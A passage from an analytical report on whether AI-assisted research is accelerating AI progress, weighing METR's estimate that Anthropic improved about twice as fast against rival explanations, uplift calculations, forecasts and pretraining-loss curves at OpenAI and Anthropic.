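No single benchmark covers the whole period, because early models fail almost every question on a hard benchmark and recent models correctly answer almost every question on an easy one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore links benchmarks through models tested on several of them. It uses a statistical fit to assign each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, with the values that best reproduce the actual scores.

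Epoch AI gives the equation for a mathematics index that works on the same principle:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

The index has an arbitrary scale, which Epoch AI sets by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so steady exponential growth in effective compute appears as a straight line. That is ordinary progress, and faster progress makes the line steeper.

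METR used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index, which also covers models the company has not released. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of one of Anthropic's models, notes that the company may tune its models more closely to its internal benchmarks, which would inflate their scores. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) adds that any such index may be biased towards showing straight lines, because people write new benchmarks in response to what models can do and developers train models in response to benchmarks.

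### Eleven weeks of access

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the assessment, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR runs on donations and does not accept payment for such work, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

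METR saw the scores of unreleased models but did not test those models itself. It dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which puts released and unreleased models on one timeline (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

The main analysis compares growth in AECI since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Growth since October 2025 relative to the earlier rate |
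|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, with fewer unreleased models | About 1.7x |
| METR's alternative analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |

The main estimate is that Anthropic made roughly as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate. The newer trend rises about 29 points a year by dprkay's reading of METR's graph, so the older one rose about 15 points a year.

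The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumed distribution of task difficulty. The estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the assumed distribution, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. That range is therefore a better guide to the uncertainty than the interval.

METR gives two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4x when it included all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the 1.4x figure would be misleading.

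METR's overall judgement is a doubling, with a plausible range of 1.3x to 3x, based partly on evidence it could not publish. The judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, and most, but not all, of the team agreed with it.

### Why METR credits AI

METR is confident that training computation did not start growing faster, so the extra progress must have come from better algorithms, data or training methods. It thinks factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025. It guesses that by October 2026 AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

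In interviews, one researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. But another said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and a third preferred a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. They told METR that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though they saw "signs of life".

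The 80% figure is the hardest part of the assessment to check. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Publishing it might not have settled the question, because much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

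Anthropic's own estimates were similar. In a public report in August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than 2x. Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below 2x and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97x from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that models from mid-July might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is some evidence of a large speed-up, but it isn't independent, because METR also relied on Anthropic's data.

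To compare the result with other estimates, we need the part of the speed-up that AI caused. If overall progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra pace, AI alone makes progress 1.8 times as fast. Taking 80% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale instead gives 2^0.8, or about 1.7, the figure the AI Futures Project uses.

### One jump or a steeper line

Claude Mythos Preview scored far above the Opus models before it. Mowshowitz grants that someone who looked only at public models could see a single step at Mythos, with the same pace of progress before and after. A single step would be much weaker evidence of a feedback loop than a lasting change in pace.

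A larger model could produce such a step. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that Mythos belongs to a new, larger class of models and suggests that Anthropic may have trained it with more computation than its usual trend would predict. If so, progress would return to a slower pace with later models. METR's finding on training computation counts against this explanation, but dprkay wonders whether the finding rules out a jump in computation or only a steeper trend.

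The unreleased models are more informative because they extend the series beyond Mythos, and it keeps rising, so a jump alone no longer fits. When dprkay allowed both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope, the data fit quite well, with the new slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from Mythos, raised the ratio to 1.69. Allowing for a jump therefore lowers the estimate of the lasting acceleration but doesn't eliminate it.

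These fits depend on few models with large error bars, and dprkay thinks the whole pattern could be noise. The estimated rate of progress also varies by model class. The Opus models alone have recently improved by about 35 points a year, faster than the Mythos line. That can't continue for long unless Opus overtakes Mythos, so dprkay suspects that Opus is catching up because Anthropic uses Mythos to train its smaller models.

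### The trend break of 2024

AI progress had already sped up once, before AI could have helped much with the research. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Its separate estimates by type of model are 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others.

To test whether the break was real, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of its four capability measures, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added more data and repeated the test. A pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted best on three measures, though several accelerating curves also predicted well.

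The fourth measure comes from WeirdML, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted this measure best. Developers had aimed reinforcement learning at the mathematics and programming tasks that dominate the other three measures, but not at this kind of task. This suggests that reinforcement learning caused the break in those three, although WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

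METR's time horizons show a similar pattern. Epoch AI finds that they began growing 40% faster in October 2024. The table combines estimates from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) with a later one from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

| Period | Doubling time of time horizons | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3x |
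| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9x |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5x |
| Estimated in April 2026 | 4 to 4.5 months | 6x to 8x |

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the models of early 2026 as continuing the fast trend that began in 2024. Their data therefore show no clear second break after October 2025, but the data end before most of the period METR studied at Anthropic. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities have since become harder to measure.

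### Whether Anthropic's break is the same one, arriving late

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's comment thread begun in 2024, offered a rival explanation after METR published its assessment. It attributes the 2024 acceleration in the industry's best scores to OpenAI, which then pulled ahead of everyone else. Anthropic's scores did not speed up until late 2025, by a similar factor of about two, and Anthropic then took the lead.

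On this account, each company sped up once. The leading scores are not rising four times as fast as before 2024, as they would be if a reasoning breakthrough had doubled the pace in 2024 and AI assistance had doubled it again in 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, so nostalgebraist asks why anyone should credit them with Anthropic's. Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later.

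Epoch AI's scores allow a rough check. The table gives the growth between pairs of models, excluding OpenAI's more expensive Pro versions. The first row uses an earlier release of the index.

| Developer | First model | Last model | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 (March 2022) | GPT-4o (May 2024) | 4.5 |
| OpenAI | o1 (December 2024) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 11.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (August 2025) | GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 12.0 |
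| Anthropic | Claude 2 (July 2023) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 11.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 13.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 18.0 |

The timing fits nostalgebraist's account, since OpenAI sped up in 2024 and Anthropic did not. Public scores also show Anthropic's later acceleration, although its size depends on which model is chosen as the endpoint. Progress in the last period was a third faster than in the one before if the period ends with Opus 5, and two-thirds faster if it ends with Claude Fable 5, which came out a few weeks earlier and scored higher.

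OpenAI is the best test of the explanation because its researchers also had coding agents in 2026. If agents can double the pace of progress, OpenAI should have sped up again, but its ordinary models did not. Its Pro versions improved quickly, by about 21 points a year between October 2025 and April 2026, but single scores are uncertain by two or three points, which over six months could account for much of the difference. OpenAI's pretraining loss also began falling much faster in early 2026, and benchmark scores up to July may not fully reflect that change.

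The rival explanation is weakest on timing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which already reasoned at length before answering, came out in February 2025, eight months before Anthropic's trend changed. Anthropic may have used reinforcement learning on a small scale at first and expanded it later, but nostalgebraist has no public data on this.

Popst had earlier made the related argument that the acceleration in ECI came at least 18 months before AI was much help with coding. Popst also suggested that the faster pace could be temporary, because companies were expanding expensive new training methods from a very low base. Raising a method's share of computation from 1% to 10% can bring large gains, but a method that already uses half of the computation can't grow tenfold without a much larger budget.

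METR and nostalgebraist both think that non-AI factors mattered a lot in late 2025, but they disagree about what kept the pace up a year later. If progress ran at 1.9 times the old rate for the whole year, and AI's share of the extra progress rose from 30% to 80%, then the contribution from other factors must have fallen from about 0.6 to about 0.2 times the old rate. That could happen if the gains from reinforcement learning were running out while AI's help grew. Or the pace may have risen during the year, as dprkay believes, from about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 to about 2 times recently.

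So a late switch to large-scale reinforcement learning is a good explanation for the start of Anthropic's acceleration. It is less convincing for October 2026, though mainly because of evidence that METR saw but can't share. If reinforcement learning drove the change, progress should slow as reinforcement learning's share of the training budget nears a limit. If AI-assisted research did, progress should keep getting faster, and other companies with similar agents should speed up too.

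### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour uplift

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that AI must be speeding up researchers by far more than 2x. The argument applies the uplift conversion above in reverse and has three steps.

The first step separates algorithms from training computation. Researchers improve only the algorithms, so algorithmic progress has to speed up by more than overall progress does. If algorithms account for a share s of normal progress,

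overall speed-up = s × speed-up of algorithmic progress + (1 − s)

For the overall pace to double, algorithmic progress must be 1 + 1/s times as fast, where s is the share of progress that comes from algorithms. That is 2.5x if the share is two-thirds and 3x if it is half. Cotra widens this range to 2x to 3x because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

The second step separates labour from experiments. Cotra assumes that research labour and experiment compute matter equally:

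speed-up of algorithmic progress = (labour uplift)^0.5

The labour uplift is then the square of the speed-up, which gives 2² to 3², or 4x to 9x.

| Speed-up of overall progress caused by AI | Algorithms' share of progress | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | Two-thirds | 1.45x | 2.1x |
| 1.7x | Two-thirds | 2.05x | 4.2x |
| 1.7x | Half | 2.4x | 5.8x |
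| 2x | Two-thirds | 2.5x | 6.3x |
| 2x | Half | 3x | 9x |

Squaring magnifies any error in METR's estimate. If AI has sped up overall progress by only 1.3x, the uplift needed is about 2x, which is within the range of estimates from earlier in 2026.

The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and computation made up for the rising difficulty. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the number of human researchers keeps growing at about its old rate. AI's uplift therefore has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months, the uplift needed is about 10x.

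We can check that guess with the growth models. Suppose that staff and experiment compute together triple research input each year, and that this was just enough to sustain the old pace. To sustain 2.5 times that pace, research input must grow by 3^2.5, or about 16x, a year. Staff and compute still supply 3x, so AI has to supply the remaining factor of 5.2. Under the square-root rule, uplift must grow by 5.2², or 27x, a year.

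| Time spent at the doubled pace | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|
| Start | 6.3x |
| 2 months | 11x |
| 6 months | 32x |
| 12 months | 170x |

Cotra's 10x corresponds to a little under two months at the faster pace. If AI had caused the whole doubling since October 2025, researchers would by now need an uplift of around 170x, and nobody reports anything close to that. Either AI's large contribution is recent, as METR thinks, or ideas have not become harder to find as quickly as the past trend implies. New training methods could explain the second possibility, because they give researchers new easy improvements to find.

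Cotra notes that 10x agrees well with what Anthropic's staff report. In October, their average estimate was that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. But this figure comes from informal emoji polls on the company's Slack, and METR treats it as very loose evidence.

As in Greenblatt's definition of uplift, Cotra's 10x means that researchers do everything ten times as fast, including thinking and reading. Giving each researcher nine assistants would achieve far less.

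### Which step of the loop got stronger

Davidson also asks whether AI progress would keep accelerating after AI fully automates AI research, even with a fixed supply of chips. Davidson goes through the feedback loop and asks how much METR's assessment should change our view of each step.

In the first step, more capable AI increases research labour. If Cotra's inference is roughly right, labour has increased enormously while AECI rose by about as much as it normally would in two years. Davidson had expected a rise of that size to add far less labour, and now considers this step much stronger.

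The second step, from more labour to more total research effort, is weak if experiments have to wait for chips. Anthropic's progress doubled without faster growth in training computation, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour hardly helps unless computation also grows faster. But a milder bottleneck could still cap progress at several times today's pace, and Anthropic's experience hasn't tested that. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks in the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident and Anthropic redacted the analysis. Davidson therefore changes this step only slightly.

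Another problem with the second step is that progress could slow sharply once training runs stop growing, if many new algorithms help only at larger scale, as the transformer did. Anthropic's training runs grew throughout the period, so its record can't show what would happen with a fixed stock of chips.

The third step is from research effort to more capable AI. Some of the acceleration came from factors other than AI, which Davidson takes as a sign that the same amount of effort was producing more progress than before. This makes the third step a little stronger than Davidson had thought.

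Davidson's argument also applies to sceptics who accept that progress doubled but deny that AI supplied much extra labour. They have to explain the doubling in another way. If neither hiring nor experiment compute sped up, research effort must have become more productive. That would strengthen the argument's third step and so still raise the chance that progress will accelerate once AI does the research.

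This applies to nostalgebraist's explanation, but less strongly than it might seem. If reinforcement learning made research more productive for a while, the third step was stronger then. It need not be stronger in 2028, when AI might be doing all the research, because developers may have used up the easy gains by then. A sceptic can also point to hiring, which two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's assessment mentioned. But hiring can explain a faster pace only if staff numbers grew faster than before.

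Davidson considers the assessment strong evidence that full automation will come sooner and moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate, but thinks it "could still go either way".

### The AI Futures Project's new forecasts

METR's estimate was well above what most forecasters had expected. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for 2026. The AI Futures Project had barely changed its forecasts in August, but in November Lifland and colleagues revised them sharply and named METR's assessment as the most important reason.

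Their main milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast in the group, a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. All of them now think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development substantially. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

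The forecast draws on several methods.

| Method | Predicted date of the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7x by November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift gained per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
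| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Extending the recent growth in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, assumes that progress continues at its current pace but gets no faster. This method still gives a date in 2027, whether or not AI caused the acceleration. However, it assumes that the faster pace will last, which Popst and nostalgebraist give reasons to doubt.

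The February 2027 forecast depends much more on AI being the cause. Lifland and colleagues ran their existing model many times with different assumptions and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate. In a typical surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the Anthropic researchers' statements that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important training work on its own. Also requiring that AI's speed-up was only 1.2x in May makes the forecast later, because it implies that AI's contribution grows more slowly than in most of the surviving runs.

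The agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than it appears from the table, because most of them use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures. If AECI exaggerates the acceleration, that one error makes several of the dates too early. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and say their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusions.

Another objection is that benchmark progress may not carry over to real research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths that ECI scores imply with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% reliability, the implied task lengths were 33 times longer than those measured at OpenAI and 41 times longer than those at Google. OpenAI's measured task lengths also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

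A constant gap would only shift the predicted dates, but if the gap is growing, each extra index point adds less to real research than the forecasts assume. METR's measurement has the same limit because it covers well-specified tasks with answers that a computer or a person can easily check. Anthropic could be improving its models twice as fast on those tasks but more slowly on the open-ended work that the Superhuman AI Researcher would have to do.

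## The faster fall in pretraining loss in 2026

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training, and it can be used to look for faster progress without relying on benchmarks. In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its models going back to GPT-3.5. Loss had begun to fall several times faster early that year. This speedup is sharper than the one METR measured at Anthropic, and it is harder to attribute to AI-assisted research because OpenAI's pretraining had hardly improved in the almost three years before it.

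### How loss falls as training grows

To calculate the loss, a developer gives a model text it has never seen and records the probability it assigns to each actual next token. For example, a model that reads "I really like" assigns some probability to "chocolate" (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.99), or 37%, and a loss of 0.76 to 47%.

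In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that pretraining loss is central to understanding AI progress. In his view, most other techniques only harness the intelligence a model gains by learning to predict a very large amount of text.

Loss falls in a regular way as training grows, a pattern called a scaling law. In a simple form,

loss = floor + k / C^α

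C is effective compute. The floor is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove, and k and α are constants that researchers fit to data. The table uses illustrative values of 0.5 for the floor, 0.1 for α and 0.90 for the starting loss.

| Effective compute | Loss | Fall from previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 0.90 | |
| 10x | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| 100x | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| 1,000x | 0.70 | 0.05 |

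Increasing compute from 1 unit to 10 lowers the loss by 0.08, and increasing it from 10 to 100 lowers the loss by slightly less. If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, loss should therefore fall a little more slowly each year.

### OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI tested its models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis, fits two connected straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The fit covers models since GPT-3.5 but leaves out one unreleased model. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range for the speed-up as roughly 4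 to 10 times, depending on how one fits the trend.

The table shows some of the losses. The first two come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and the others from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report.

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
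| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 |

Most of the early improvement came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that loss then changed little until GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4, and began improving again with GPT-5.3. GPT-4.5 was an exception because it was a larger model.

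The ratio of seven is high partly because the earlier rate was low. Under the illustrative scaling law, a fall of 0.022 a year means that effective compute grew only about 1.7x a year. That is less than most estimates of algorithmic progress, before counting any growth in computation, so the slow years need an explanation as much as the fast one does.

### Two years of research at once

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment thread on LessWrong, explains both periods without any help from AI. According to gw, it is basically common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model called Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research progress coming to fruition at the same time. That is almost exactly when METR's line bends.

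On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. It also had a compute overhang, meaning far more chips than its earlier training runs had used, so it could quickly make the runs larger.

The later models fit too. A model with the same pretraining as GPT-6.2 Astra seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. From this, gw infers a gap of five or six months after Spud. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so OpenAI would have had time in that gap for a few overlapping runs of increasing size.

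gw does not claim that this is definitely what happened, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out of its analysis.

A rough calculation supports the idea. Loss fell from 0.904 to 0.761 in the two and a half years between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra. The table uses the scaling law, again with α at 0.1, to estimate how much effective compute that drop required. The last column converts the result into years of ordinary progress, using Epoch AI's estimate that effective compute in the field grows tenfold a year.

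| Assumed floor | Increase in effective compute needed | Years of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 28x | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 79x | 1.9 |
| 0.6 | 580x | 2.8 |

For all three floors, OpenAI ended up roughly where a company making steady progress since GPT-4o would have been, or somewhat behind it. The steep fall in 2026 could be OpenAI catching up to an ordinary trend after a period of little progress. But the values of α and the floor for OpenAI's code are not public, and a higher α would reduce the number of years.

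GPT-4.5 provides some further support. Mowshowitz notes that its loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, which was in use by May 2026. The first part of the 2026 improvement therefore only brought OpenAI's main models back to a loss the company had already reached in February 2025 with the larger GPT-4.5.

The evidence gw gives for the delay is weak, since it consists of a company president's remark and industry reporting. A delay also doesn't rule out help from AI, because coding agents could have helped OpenAI fix its pretraining or apply the accumulated ideas faster.

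### More computation or AI-assisted research

A company that suddenly trains on many more chips would also see its loss fall faster, even if its research had not sped up. Training computation for notable models has grown about fourfold a year, or 32-fold over two and a half years. In the calculation above, that much growth could explain the whole fall since GPT-4o if the floor is 0.4, but not if it is 0.5 or 0.6. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training computation on the horizontal axis. If the new models lay on the same curve as the old ones, computation would be enough to explain the faster fall.

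AI-assisted research does not easily explain the start of the break. If a large training run takes three to four months, a model that appeared in February or March 2026 must have begun training in 2025, using methods researchers had chosen even earlier. Estimates of researcher uplift for 2025 imply that by the end of the year AI made algorithmic progress perhaps 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast, which is far too little to explain a sevenfold change in the trend.

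AI could have contributed more to the later models. Suppose loss normally falls by 0.057 a year, OpenAI's average since GPT-4o, and AI assistance makes it fall 1.5 times as fast. Loss would then fall by about 0.09 a year, a little over half the rate METR measured for 2026. So even if AI contributed substantially, a backlog or a jump in computation could still explain part of the faster fall.

The forecast of Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also suggests that AI's largest effect is still to come. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. If AI had already caused most of the faster fall in loss in 2026, he would probably have said so, although OpenAI may have reasons to keep the causes secret.

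### Doubts about the measurement

OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, which makes each score less certain. But it tested all the models on the same code, and the loss is unlikely to have fallen across several successive models by chance.

A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could distort the earlier part of the curve. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the loss per token can rise even if a model predicts the text equally well. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer, and OpenAI switched to o200k with GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this switch.

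If the new tokens were 5% longer on average, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would be about 0.96 in the new units. The move to GPT-4o would then be a real improvement of about 0.05, almost none of which is visible on the chart. Correcting for the longer tokens would make the early trend steeper and the break smaller, but it would not remove the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. One reason for concern is that developers have trained recent models on more code, so the models could have become much better at predicting code without improving as much at predicting other text.

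Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tests a version of this objection on 19 reasoning models with public parameters. It measures their losses on web pages, code and miscellaneous text, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses were strongly correlated, and using code instead of web pages hardly changed the relationship between loss and capability. This makes Ord's concern less likely to explain the break, but none of the tests used OpenAI's own codebase. If AI agents wrote part of that code, newer models trained on similar agents' work might predict it unusually well.

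### A weaker bend at Anthropic

Anthropic can serve as a comparison, because nobody has claimed that its pretraining stalled for two years. Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The table gives the main points, as 机器之心 reports them.

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
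| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Anthropic's loss curve appears to bend, but much less than OpenAI's. Loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview and about 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the latest unreleased model, roughly twice as fast. The later rate may be too high because it is measured to an unreleased model, and companies have those months before they could sell them. Measured to the best released model, Fable 5.2, which has a loss of 0.237, the later rate is at most about 0.03 a year.

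It is unclear when loss began to fall faster. 机器之心 quotes no individual losses between February 2025 and April 2026, but reports that loss fell by about 0.012 between mid-2024 and mid-2025, which puts it at about 0.267 in mid-2025. From then until Mythos Preview, it fell by roughly 0.02 a year, close to the average rate since Claude 1. The clearest change therefore comes after April 2026. These figures are too coarse to confirm that Anthropic's progress sped up in October 2025, when METR's comparison using the capabilities index begins.

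Anthropic and OpenAI use different test data and units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. One way to compare them is by percentage.

| Company | Fall in loss per year before the bend | Fall in loss per year after the bend |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2% | 19% |
| Anthropic | 7% | 18%, or at most 13% for released models |

Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that OpenAI's curve was relatively flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies' recent rates are fairly similar, and the largest difference is in the earlier years. Techkoll reports that METR reached a similar view in an update.

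This fits gw's account of why OpenAI's break is so large, but a delay at OpenAI cannot explain the smaller acceleration at Anthropic. AI-assisted research may explain it, as METR believes it may explain Anthropic's faster benchmark progress, but the loss data alone don't show that it does.

Very large training runs are a less likely cause at Anthropic. Its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations in training, often far less. Training computation could still have grown a lot while staying below that level. Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities, but neither his statement nor McCandlish's distinguishes AI's contribution from people's.

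### Why capability scores show no matching break

The benchmark scores of OpenAI's models did not accelerate in 2026, though they might have been expected to if the company's pretraining improved several times faster that year. Techkoll describes a note, published on 5 December, in which Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich of METR look for a reason. Neither Epoch AI's capabilities index nor METR's own version, the METR Capability Index, has a break at the same time as the loss curve.

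The note suggests that benchmark scores depend both on how well the underlying model predicts text and on how well the finished model uses many output tokens, for instance by reasoning through a problem, checking its work and trying again. These two abilities can improve separately. Models can use output tokens flexibly on both indices, so a model can score much higher without better pretraining.

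Anthropic's AECI scores for OpenAI's models illustrate the idea.

| Change of model | Time between releases | Fall in loss | Rise in AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o3 | 11 months | 0.002 | 22 points |
| o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra | 19 months | 0.141 | 27 points |

Between GPT-4o and o3, capability rose by about 24 points a year with almost no change in loss. Lorica attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell sharply, but capability rose by only about 17 points a year. Gains from reasoning may have slowed just as gains from pretraining returned, which would explain why the index has no break in 2026. It would also explain why the break in OpenAI's index scores came in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, as nostalgebraist observed.

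The gain in capability from a given fall in loss also varies between models. GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher, without being a reasoning model. At that rate, the fall in loss from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra should have added about 50 points, nearly twice the actual rise. Lower loss may help a model less when it already reasons well, or the benchmarks may measure the improvement poorly.

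Ivanov's models give a rough idea of how much progress a loss curve misses. Among models with the same loss, scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). That is about half the rate of the best open models, which improved by 13.3 points a year. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models such as OpenAI's.

METR's explanation is still a hypothesis, and its researchers publish such notes with less review than its reports get. If the explanation is right, capabilities can improve at a steady rate even while the causes of the improvement change greatly. A forecaster who extends the trend is assuming that when gains from one source run out, gains from another will replace them at about the same time.

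### Predictions for the next models

The explanations for OpenAI's break lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | What should happen next | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed research | Loss falls more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog | When researchers first had each idea that improved the new models |
| More computation | Loss keeps falling quickly only while training runs keep growing quickly | Training computation for each model |
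| AI-assisted research | Loss keeps falling quickly, or faster, even with the same computation | Old and new training methods compared at equal computation, with a record of AI's part in each improvement |
| Measurement error | The break shrinks or disappears on other text | Loss per character on several kinds of text |

Training computation for each model would be the most useful of these figures, because it would show how much of the break remains for algorithms to explain. To learn who improved the algorithms, OpenAI would have to examine its research records. Improvements that people devised in 2024 but could not use until 2026 would support gw's explanation. If most of the improvements date from 2026 and came largely from agents, AI would be the better explanation.

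The next few losses will provide some evidence even without such records. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. The unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November 2026, and when OpenAI reaches that range depends strongly on which rate continues.

| Annual fall in loss | Reaches 0.70 | Reaches 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
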